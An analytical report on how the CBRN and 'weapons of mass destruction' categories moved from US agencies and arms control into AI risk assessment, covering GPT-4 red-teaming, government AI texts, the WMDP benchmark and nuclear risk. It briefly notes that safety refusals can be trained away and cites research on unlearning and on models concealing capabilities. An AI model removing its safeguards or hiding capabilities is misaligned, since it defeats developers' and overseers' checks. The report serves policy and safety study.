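Other agencies kept their own definitions of weapons of mass destruction. An article in War on the Rocks reports that Carus found 20 definitions within the US government. According to the article, the Defense and State departments concentrate on nuclear weapons and a defined list of chemical and biological warfare agents, while the FBI counts any chemical or biological substance used to harm people, as well as high explosives. An incident that the Pentagon considers an ordinary crime could therefore be a weapons of mass destruction case for the FBI.

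### The Department of Homeland Security's office

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in late 2017, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Passes Bill Authorizing Countering WMD Office In DHS*. Congress wrote the office into law on 21 December 2018 with *Public Law 115–387*. In a letter quoted by HSToday, committee leaders described its mission as planning for, detecting and protecting against the importation and use of CBRN materials in the United States.

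The older Domestic Nuclear Detection Office formed the core of the new office. A DHS official quoted in Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model* said the office would build on existing authorities for intelligence analysis and technology development in radiological and nuclear detection, and apply them to chemical and biological detection. Methods of planning and buying equipment may well carry over, but detection itself carries over less easily, because a port monitor can pick up radiation from a passing lorry and a sealed vial of bacteria emits nothing comparable.

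The office's legal authorisation lapsed at the end of 2023, although Congress kept funding it. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* attributed the failed renewal to procedural manoeuvres by Senator Rand Paul. It also reported that the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, and that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was close to shutting it. The office had produced the department's 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats.

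In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed to dismantle the office and divide up its work. The official who led the office from 2023 to 2025 objected in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, and warned of a drone swarm spraying a chemical over a packed stadium. In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced the *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* to extend the office's authorisation. Congress instead agreed to the closure in a spending act that became law on 30 April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*.

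The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the functions went. The table groups the functions by recipient and totals the rounded amounts.

| Recipient within DHS | Functions received | Funding, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Operational support, training and exercises, the Securing the Cities programme and the Biological Support Program | $217 million |
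| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk and detection planning, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, technical forensics and development of detectors | $54 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation portal monitors, other large detection systems and some portable detectors | $42 million |
| Coast Guard, Secret Service and Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | $4 million |

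The total is about $374 million, some 9% below the office's 2025 budget of $409 million, so most of the work continued under other managers. FEMA, the disaster agency, received well over half the money. That fits the responder's case for grouping the hazards, since they have the most in common in training and local preparedness. The radiation monitors went to the border agency that uses them.

In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a commentary on a chemical security blog, Coyle (2026) thought both of those transfers sensible, but worried that the civil service coordinator who now oversees the dispersed programmes has less influence in the department than the assistant secretary who had headed the office. Coyle also wanted Congress to rewrite the 2018 law, which still described an office that no longer existed.

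The arrangement may not last. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration asked for a new office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in its 2027 budget request, dated 3 April 2026, a few weeks before the closure became law. The office would combine strategy, threat analysis, biosurveillance, research and grants. The 2026 act instead divided much of this work among several parts of the department. Under the proposal, border officials would still buy the large radiation detectors.

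### Fentanyl as a hard case

The administration widened the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction" while it was seeking to close its office for such weapons. On 15 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which designates illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* notes that the designation also covers the drug's "core precursor chemicals", such as piperidone.

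In the executive order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that illicit fentanyl is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because two milligrams can kill. He also raises the possibility of a "concentrated, large-scale terror attack", a passage that Beck (2025) highlights in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*.

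The order is partly reasonable. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that contained relatives of fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Someone who released such a substance to kill people would be using a chemical weapon under any ordinary definition. But US criminal law already covered weapons that kill by releasing toxic chemicals, so the order was not needed to cover such an attack. It adds the drug trade to the category, although people in that trade's market die one at a time from doses they took themselves.

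Supporters of the designation can point to the scale of those deaths. Overdoses involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, killed more than 70,000 Americans a year in 2022 and 2023, far more than all the chemical and biological terrorist attacks in the country's history. By number of deaths, fentanyl would have a stronger claim to the designation than sarin, but so would tobacco. Death counts also don't show whether anyone is using a substance as a weapon, and drug dealers usually want their customers to survive and keep buying.

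Emergency responders' reason for grouping CBRN hazards does not help much either. Paramedics treat an ordinary overdose with an antidote and breathing support. They would need a cordon or a decontamination line only in the hypothetical attack.

Labelling fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction may mainly be a way to gain legal powers and money. US law allows the military to assist the Justice Department in an emergency involving weapons of mass destruction, and the order directs the defense secretary and the attorney general to decide whether the fentanyl threat justifies this help. *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, published in Filter, a magazine critical of the drug war, traces the idea back at least seven years and attributes it to officials who wanted access to funds for countering such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’*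 (2025) warned of militarised policing and abusive military action.

The order came during a controversy over US strikes on Venezuelan boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. One expert told PolitiFact that the designation could serve as a "political hook for military action", but said presidents already claimed such broad powers that they hardly needed it. PolitiFact added that most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, not Venezuela.

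Congress did not follow the new usage consistently. In its explanatory statement for the act that closed the weapons office, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked for a briefing on research into fentanyl detection and treated the subject as drug interdiction.

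## How the category entered AI assessment

OpenAI applied the category to a language model in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The accompanying *GPT-4 System Card* describes at length the model's risks and what OpenAI had done to reduce them. One section covers the "proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons", although a footnote narrows the subject to unconventional ones. The section may have been the first of its kind. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gaulkin (2023) quoted John Burden, a Cambridge researcher on AI evaluation, who could not recall another case in which a developer had devoted whole paragraphs to such tests of a real system.

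### Four "dual-use domains" and a NATO footnote

OpenAI wrote that it had tested GPT-4 in "four dual-use domains" to see whether the model could give people the information they needed to "develop, acquire, or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological, and chemical weapons". The company took its definition of "dual-use" from the US Commerce Department's page on export licences, which applies the term to things with both commercial and military or proliferation uses. OpenAI's section on this testing lists the four CBRN categories without using the abbreviation. The verb "disperse" fits a gas, a pathogen or radioactive dust, but not a nuclear explosion.

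OpenAI used NATO's definition of proliferation, which it reproduced in a footnote. The definition covers efforts by "state or non-state actors" to make, obtain, keep or move chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the means of delivering them, or related material. Gaulkin suggested that no Silicon Valley company had cited this definition in a product announcement before.

On a version of the same web page from about 2012, NATO defined proliferation as attempts to obtain or use "nuclear, chemical or biological weapons", the old NBC grouping. It already used the term CBRN elsewhere on the page, but mainly to describe threats its forces had to defend against. NATO had added radiological weapons to the definition by the time OpenAI consulted the page in February 2023. OpenAI might have included them anyway, because CBRN was by then a common term.

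NATO still distinguishes between "weapons of mass destruction" and "CBRN", which AI documents tend to merge. NATO's *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* (2026) describes a weapon of mass destruction as one that uses CBRN materials and can cause widespread devastation and loss of life. CBRN refers only to the type of substance, whatever its origin, so it includes accidental releases. A developer that tests whether its model helps with "CBRN weapons" has therefore specified what the weapons contain but not how much harm they must be able to do.

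OpenAI wrote that access to GPT-4 was by itself "an insufficient condition for proliferation". It called information one of several "ingredients" and noted that an attacker would also need equipment and dual-use items, which are often hard to get because of export controls and licensing. This caveat is sound, but OpenAI applied it to all four hazards at once, without discussing which ingredient is scarcest for each weapon or mentioning plutonium or enriched uranium.

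### What the testers found

The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a key danger was GPT-4's ability to find public but obscure information and present it in terms a non-expert could understand. It thought this would most help individuals and non-state groups without scientific training.

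The model also gave general information about past weapons programmes and useful comments on testers' plans for acquiring materials. It could reproduce some public information about radiological devices and harmful biochemical compounds, but the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Many answers were too vague or impractical to use, or contained mistakes that could have delayed an attacker. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, and the model did worse when testers asked for multi-step instructions. It also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity.

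These findings are hard to weigh. OpenAI did not report how many questions the testers asked or how much time they saved on average, and Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed. The testers were also experts, while OpenAI was mainly worried about non-experts. An expert can spot a wrong answer that would mislead a non-expert, so the time experts saved is weak evidence of uplift for non-experts.

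The results also cover the four hazards unevenly. OpenAI reported specific findings on radiological devices, biochemical compounds and pathogens, but none on nuclear weapons, which appear only in the list of domains and in the NATO footnote. The testers may have found nothing remarkable, or OpenAI may have withheld what they found. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI research scientist credited with the non-proliferation testing, wrote that the aim was to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors".

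### Who the testers were

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 contributed to its work on all of GPT-4's risks. The company looked for people in fields including chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. It did not list radiological weapons as a separate field.

Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, studied how AI could affect the risk of unintended conflict between countries. She told Gaulkin that she had spent roughly ten hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training. The tests covered disinformation, hacking and the poisoning of data to disrupt military systems, which have little to do with building a weapon. Other testers knew about chemical weapons and about verifying nuclear warheads for arms control, so at least some of the expertise came straight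 from the older field.

Neither Kahn nor the outside experts Gaulkin interviewed found GPT-4 itself very alarming. "I didn't think it was that scary," Kahn said. Burden doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such a weapon. Yong-Bee Lim, of the Council on Strategic Risks, welcomed the passage about ingredients and noticed that the model did not seem to supply the scientific steps that come after acquiring material. Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, worried more about models connected to the internet and about developers with weaker safeguards. They were all judging a 2023 model, which newer models have long since surpassed.

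OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers had shaped the results. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought its recruitment had probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It added in a footnote that its list of risks was not meant as an ideal taxonomy, but would still favour some points of view despite this disclaimer, citing *Sorting Things Out*, a book by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star about the consequences of classification.

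### The official texts side by side

The US government adopted a similar list four months later, but left out nuclear weapons. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reports. In the text of the commitments, which is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to test major new models with significant attention to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks". The document does not contain the word "nuclear".

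The drafters may have forgotten the word "nuclear", or they may have meant "radiological" to cover both hazards. They may also have left nuclear weapons out on purpose, because secrecy laws limit what a company can test. The document does not explain the omission. If it was deliberate, it was an odd choice on grounds of danger, because nuclear weapons are far more destructive than radiological ones. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

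The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), an association of large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they asked developers to pay attention to all four CBRN risks: "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks".

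President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example was making it much easier for non-experts to obtain or use CBRN weapons. The other two were enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

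The European Union followed in 2024 with its AI Act. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, names CBRN risks among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose models. It attributes the list to "international approaches".

| Text | Hazards named | Wording about help with weapons | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical | "necessary information to proliferators" | None; a company's own document |
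| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | Voluntary |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Bound federal agencies until January 2025 |
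| EU AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" | Helps to interpret a binding law but creates no duty itself |

The G7 text clearly derives from the White House text or a common source. Both documents follow the word "risks" with "such as the ways in which", then continue to "weapons development, design" and "acquisition, or use". The G7 version and the EU recital both drop the comma after "design". The passages on cyberattacks match even more closely, and both include the remark that such capabilities "might be appropriate to include in a system".

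The wording of Biden's order resembles the others less closely. It has "barrier of entry" where they have "barriers to entry", and its verbs are "design, synthesize, acquire, or use". "Synthesize" is a term from chemistry and biology that doesn't fit nuclear weapons. The order also joins the four hazards with "or", so a model that greatly helped non-experts with only one of them could have met the definition.

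A model met the definition even if it had technical safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained why in CNAS (2023), a set of annotations to the order: developers often train a model to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can easily train those refusals away. The definition therefore depended on the worst a model could do, which OpenAI had also tried to find out when it gave testers early versions of GPT-4.

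### The Homeland Security report

Biden's order also told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to study how AI could be misused to develop or produce CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". DHS (2024) announced the resulting report on 29 April 2024, about 180 days after the order. It released the report on 24 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The department warned that wide access to advanced AI might give attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

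The report had a narrower focus than this warning suggests. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), it concentrated on chemical and biological agents. Its contributors included experts from DHS, the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside testing organisations. The official quoted in Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) mentioned only chemical and biological threats, and Axios' *DHS* (2024) treated the report as a biosecurity story. CDO Magazine's headline nevertheless gives the impression that nuclear threats were one of the report's main subjects.

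The study's focus on chemical and biological hazards was reasonable, since the order had asked for it and advice plausibly matters more where attackers lack skill than where they lack material. But the official study then circulated under the CBRN label, which also covers radiological and nuclear hazards. Citing it as a government finding that AI increases "CBRN risk" would be misleading if none of its evidence concerns radiological or nuclear weapons.

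### How the category travelled

Hired experts, copied phrases and legal definitions probably all helped bring the CBRN category from arms control and emergency planning into AI assessment, though the evidence for each differs.

OpenAI says it recruited specialists in chemistry, biological risks and nuclear risks, and that it borrowed definitions from NATO and the Commerce Department. Scharre, who commented on drafts of the GPT-4 document, later annotated Biden's CBRN clause. Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and Mantas Mazeika tested GPT-4 and later helped write a benchmark with "weapons of mass destruction" in its name.

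We can only infer that the experts brought the four-part grouping with them. OpenAI described starting with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest and choosing testers for their experience in those areas, so it may have had the category first and hired people to fit it. The people involved also did not all agree on what mattered. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in assessing AI systems, was another of those who commented on drafts of the GPT-4 document. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites later work by her and colleagues in warning that too narrow a focus on advanced capabilities could distract from the hazards of current AI.

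Copying is the best-documented route, because the White House, G7 and EU texts share whole phrases, and the G7 and EU texts omit the same comma. The texts do not show who did the copying. The United States belongs to the G7, so American officials could have supplied the wording, but a drafter from any member country could have taken it from the White House website. Whoever wrote the July phrase may also have got it from one of the companies. Agreement among these documents is therefore weak evidence that governments separately examined the four hazards and reached the same conclusion.

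Once the category was written into legal definitions, institutions had to act on it. Biden's order required the DHS report, and DHS assigned the work to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. That office existed to counter CBRN threats, so it had little reason to ask whether the four hazards belonged together.

The order's effect on companies is less certain. In December 2023, weeks after Biden signed it, OpenAI made CBRN one of the risk categories in its first safety framework. The timing suggests that the order influenced OpenAI, but the company had tested GPT-4 for the same four hazards before the order existed. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, but developers kept the category. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published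 the following month, found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all included CBRN weapons among the risks they covered. By then companies evidently had their own reasons to keep the category, or at least no reason to reconsider it.

Under Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release. Agencies decide which models qualify by testing their advanced cyber capabilities, according to DLA Piper (2026). A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore not qualify, even though it could have met Biden's definition.

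### From finding proliferators to testing models

The question behind the category changed as it moved into AI assessment. NATO's definition of proliferation starts with a state or group trying to obtain a weapon. Proliferation analysts want to know who is buying what, with whose money and why. In its 2009 policy on weapons of mass destruction, since replaced, NATO called for intelligence on proliferation networks, their financing and the intentions of possible adversaries.

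AI developers are poorly placed to answer such questions. They have no spies or customs records, and an unreleased model has no customers to investigate. They can instead ask whether the model would make such a weapon easier to get for someone who wanted one. OpenAI came close to asking this question in 2023. It adopted NATO's definition, which emphasizes actors, but did not ask its testers to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 to seek a weapon. The White House commitments four months later explicitly addressed how "systems can lower barriers to entry".

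A developer can investigate the new question before release, while there is still time to add safeguards, and without needing a suspect. The question also covers attackers whom no intelligence agency has noticed, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult before its sarin attacks.

NATO's definition covers states as well as terrorists, whereas Biden's order referred only to non-experts. Government weapons programmes employ experts, so a model could help such a programme a great deal without lowering any barrier for non-experts. The order's wording fits nuclear weapons particularly badly, because only states have built them so far.

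A second difficulty is that "barrier" can mean information, skill, equipment, money or material. Suppose an attacker needs correct information and a certain material, and the chances of getting them are independent. Suppose also that a model raises the chance of having the correct information from 50% to 100%. If the attacker has a 50% chance of obtaining the material, the chance of having both rises from 25% to 50%. If the chance of obtaining the material is one in 10,000, the chance of having both rises from 0.005% to 0.01%.

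In both of these invented examples, the model removes the same obstacle and doubles the attacker's chances, but it adds 25 percentage points in the first and only 0.005 in the second. The second case might still deserve attention if the weapon were nuclear, because the harm could be thousands of times greater. To tell which case is worse, an assessor needs to know not only whether the model lowers barriers but also what the other barriers are and how much harm is likely, and a test of the model's knowledge doesn't measure either of these.

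### A benchmark named after weapons of mass destruction

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. It is a proxy because the questions test knowledge related to dangerous work and do not ask for the work itself. This makes it a good test of how far the label can differ from what is measured. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), earlier tests of this kind were mostly private and narrow, which made it hard for outside researchers to study the problem.

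Of WMDP's 3,668 questions, 1,987 are about cybersecurity, 1,273 about biology and 408 about chemistry. The benchmark is named after weapons of mass destruction, but more than half of it covers cybersecurity, which the UN's 1948 definition did not list, and it has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Only the loosest of Carus's six families of definitions would readily include cyberattacks.

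*Exploration Hacking* describes the WMDP benchmark as a response to concerns in Biden's order about "biological, cyber, and chemical weapons". The order named CBRN weapons in one clause and cyber operations in another. The paper's description combines the two and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

Li and colleagues wanted to reduce hazardous knowledge as well as measure it. They proposed an unlearning method, which alters a trained model so that it does worse on a chosen subject but keeps its other abilities. Researchers still use WMDP to compare such methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tested a new one on two small language models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, checking whether scores fell on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions but held up on a general-knowledge test. The new method lowered scores on the dangerous subjects more than an older method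 did, and kept general accuracy slightly higher.

That is a fair way to compare unlearning methods, since any well-defined body of knowledge might do, but a poor way to judge whether a model is safe with respect to weapons of mass destruction. Of the four CBRN hazards, those results covered only biology. WMDP labels its sections clearly, so a careful reader can see the gap, but a single average hides it. A developer could report a very low WMDP score without having run any test designed for radiological or nuclear weapons.

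## Reasons for including nuclear and radiological risks

AI developers include nuclear and radiological weapons on their lists of risks, although a lack of information is not usually what stops people from building them. How these risks came to be listed is a separate question from whether they belong there, because a company might copy a list without much thought and still be right to test for everything on it.

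### Why developers included them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework, gives the fullest account of a developer's reasons. It made CBRN threats one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. On this account, OpenAI included nuclear risks because a nuclear weapon could plainly cause harm that severe.

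The rest of the framework gives this explanation little support. To explain the severity of its highest CBRN risk level, OpenAI gave the example of a new pathogen that could kill millions, and its example of basic training was an introductory biology course. OpenAI did not mention a nuclear or radiological weapon in its reasons for any of the four CBRN risk levels. It wrote that help for people with basic training called for drastic action "especially for biological and chemical risks", because the material requirements for these were "not as onerous". So in December 2023 the company already knew the main reason for treating the four hazards differently, but it gave them a single scale.

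Administrative convenience explains the single scale better. OpenAI wrote that its decisions to group certain risks were "motivated by operational efficiencies" and by the wish for a fairly compact list. It was describing all its groupings, not just CBRN. Convenience also explains only why nuclear weapons share a category with pathogens, not why the framework covers nuclear weapons at all. OpenAI's arguments for keeping its main categories separate count against grouping the CBRN risks. It wanted specialists to design tests for each category, but a virologist and a weapons physicist have little expertise in common. It also pointed out that models may improve at different rates in different fields, which applies within CBRN too.

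There is better evidence that OpenAI started from a ready-made list. It had tested GPT-4 for all four hazards before it had a framework. While the company was still writing the framework, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI named CBRN as one of four priority areas in a statement to the US Senate. OpenAI was therefore using the category before it published thresholds and the reasons for them. It may have reviewed each hazard separately in private, but it published no such review.

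The role of government interest is less clear. OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments left out nuclear weapons, but President Biden's order, signed seven weeks before the framework appeared, included them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testing began too late to influence OpenAI's original list, but it may help explain why developers continued to consider nuclear risks, especially since Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offered the resulting approach to other companies as a blueprint.

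Developers therefore most likely listed all four hazards because they inherited the category, and most likely kept them together because it was convenient. Severity was a real reason to include nuclear weapons, but no document from this period shows a developer making that case separately for radiological weapons.

### The argument for inclusion

A good case for including these hazards does not depend on how they got onto the list. It has four premises:

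1. A nuclear or radiological attack could cause severe harm.
2. Lack of knowledge is one of the obstacles that attackers face.
3. An AI model can supply some of that knowledge.
4. A developer cannot rule this out alone.

Nobody disputes that nuclear weapons can cause severe harm. Whether radiological weapons can depends on what counts as severe. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is right that most dirty bombs would kill few people with radiation, such a weapon could reach this threshold only through contamination and economic disruption, and only in an extreme case.

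The difficulty of obtaining fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, counts against the second premise. In *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) summed up AI's likely effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". A US defence agency funded their year-long study, which drew on interviews, a workshop and a survey of specialists. They concluded that acquiring and processing fissile material is still the fundamental challenge. AI cannot produce the material, and they did not expect it to reduce the overall cost and risk of a weapons programme by much.

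The risk of being caught makes fissile material even harder for an attacker to obtain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons. It attributes the success of monitoring after the Cold War to the difficulty of getting fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear facilities. Inspectors concentrate on the material because the final assembly of a weapon is much harder to observe.

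These points are consistent with the second premise, which is only that knowledge is one obstacle among several, but they mean an attacker gains much less when that obstacle disappears. The small number of nuclear states makes detection look more reliable than it has been. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, a failure that led to wider inspection powers.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of knowledge involved. According to Bajema and Zarka, open scientific literature covers the basic science of nuclear weapons well, while governments keep critical design details secret. A model mainly makes the public information more convenient to use, and its training data should not include the secret details. Specialists disagree about how much a model could help with practical know-how. Many of Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that anyone who needs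 AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. Allison and Herzog, however, expect language models to guide less experienced staff through work that used to require experts.

Neither side had much direct evidence. Bajema and Zarka relied on expert judgement, and between 20 and 42 people answered most of their core nuclear questions. Allison and Herzog mostly extrapolated from general progress in AI. The disagreement is also within a small community, since Bajema and Herzog both have posts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

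Developers have endorsed the fourth premise. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone". This is true, but it does not show that the risk is large, and a company could say the same of any danger it lacked the means to study. The difficulty is a better reason to ask a government to run the tests than to give a company a threshold it cannot measure.

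### Where in the process a model could help

A nuclear weapons programme involves many kinds of work, so whether a model "helps with nuclear weapons" is too broad a question to be useful. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) divides possible help into five pathways: outlining a production process, giving technical assistance when something goes wrong, writing code for simulations, designing parts, and sending designs to a manufacturer.

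Stewart also proposed questions to ask about any such help. The first two are whether the model can produce relevant output at all and whether it adds anything to what is already online, especially tacit knowledge. The others are whether blocking the output would be proportionate, whether the law already restricts it, and whether control is practical when anyone can download some models.

Stewart thought an outline of a production process would add little to what books and websites already provide, and that blocking it would usually be disproportionate. Technical assistance is more serious, partly because export controls cover it, so a developer whose model advised a foreign national might break the law. Stewart thought simulation code was one of the areas where models were most likely to be of real help. Designing parts and having them made seemed beyond the models of early 2024. That judgement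 is out of date, but the distinctions between pathways are still useful.

Stewart sorted help by type, not by stage of production, and recommended studying each weapon separately. But the paper also lists the steps in making a nuclear weapon, so the types of help can be matched to those steps. The pairings and remaining obstacles in this table extend Stewart's framework and are not findings from the paper.

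| Stage of a nuclear programme | Help a model might give | Main obstacle that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling uranium | Planning and general technical advice | Access to ore and an industrial site |
| Enriching uranium, or running a reactor and reprocessing its fuel | Troubleshooting and simulation | Controlled equipment, large facilities and the risk of detection |
| Designing a weapon | Code and simulation | Secret data, and few chances to check a design by experiment |
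| Manufacturing and assembling it | Design of parts, troubleshooting and perhaps contact with manufacturers | The fissile material itself, plus hands-on skill |

An AI model can help most with weapon design, which people can do largely on computers, and least with obtaining fissile material, the step that stops most attempts. Strong results on a test limited to design questions could therefore be weak evidence that anyone is closer to having a bomb.

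The framework covers radiological weapons in less detail because their makers would not need to produce the material. The important question is whether a model helps someone acquire a dangerous source.

### States, smuggling and future models

Supporters of inclusion can accept that the material is hard to obtain and reply that this mainly stops terrorists rather than states. Bajema and Zarka found that states with expertise and money stand to gain most from AI, which their respondents saw as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Established nuclear powers have already refined their designs, so newcomers may gain more from help with design. A government that gets a bomb two years sooner, or with less warning to its neighbours, could do enormous harm even if it would eventually have built one without AI.

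This is a good reason to worry about AI and proliferation, but a weaker reason to test whether public chatbots help novices. Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to build specialised systems with their own data, which a company's safeguards would not affect. Less wealthy states are more likely to depend on public models, so a developer's precautions would matter most in their case.

States may also struggle to use AI. Allison and Herzog discuss the political scientist Montgomery's argument that complexity, tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programmes and could also slow the adoption of AI. They reply that AI is a general-purpose commercial product, so many countries will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of military drone operations. The comparison addresses the shortage of AI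 skills, but not the difficulty of obtaining an enrichment plant, which can't be bought the way a drone can.

A more direct reply is that AI could make nuclear material easier to procure or smuggle, even though it cannot make plutonium. Bajema and Zarka think it may help a proliferator source or divert material covertly, and Allison and Herzog worry that AI combined with new manufacturing methods could undermine trade controls. This reply may be even stronger for radiological weapons, since thousands of civilian sites use the material they need. But somebody still has to get past the licensing checks, guards and border detectors, and investigators can also use AI to spot suspicious patterns in trade and shipping records.

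Allison and Herzog model this contest between concealment and detection with a simple Relative Advantage Index, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t), where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time t and D is the international community's ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection well ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis. Suppose P doubles twice, to 80, while one round of investment raises D to 70. The index would then be +10, meaning that a programme would be easier to hide than to find.

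The index's starting values are assumptions chosen to reflect a general view that detection is ahead, and Allison and Herzog say the index is not meant to predict anything. It does clarify their disagreement with the material argument. Both sides agree that material and detection are the main barriers today, but they disagree on whether those barriers will stay as strong when AI improves faster than inspection agencies can adapt.

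The last reply to the objection is that future models may pose a greater risk. Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's effect was "not yet revolutionary" but could change quickly, particularly if AI systems gain physical skills through robotics. Nuclear weapons would still require fissile material, so better models alone would not defeat the objection. But the possibility of rapid change justifies repeating the assessment periodically, with questions about acquisition, concealment and help to states as well as help to novices.

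### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria, informed in part by Meta's framework, for deciding which capabilities to track most closely. A capability qualifies only if its risk meets all five. OpenAI did not say which criteria nuclear and radiological risks failed to meet, so the assessments in the last two columns are this report's, based on the evidence above.

| Criterion | What it requires | Nuclear | Radiological |
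|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes for a state; doubtful for a small group without material | Doubtful: a device is plausible, severe harm much less so |
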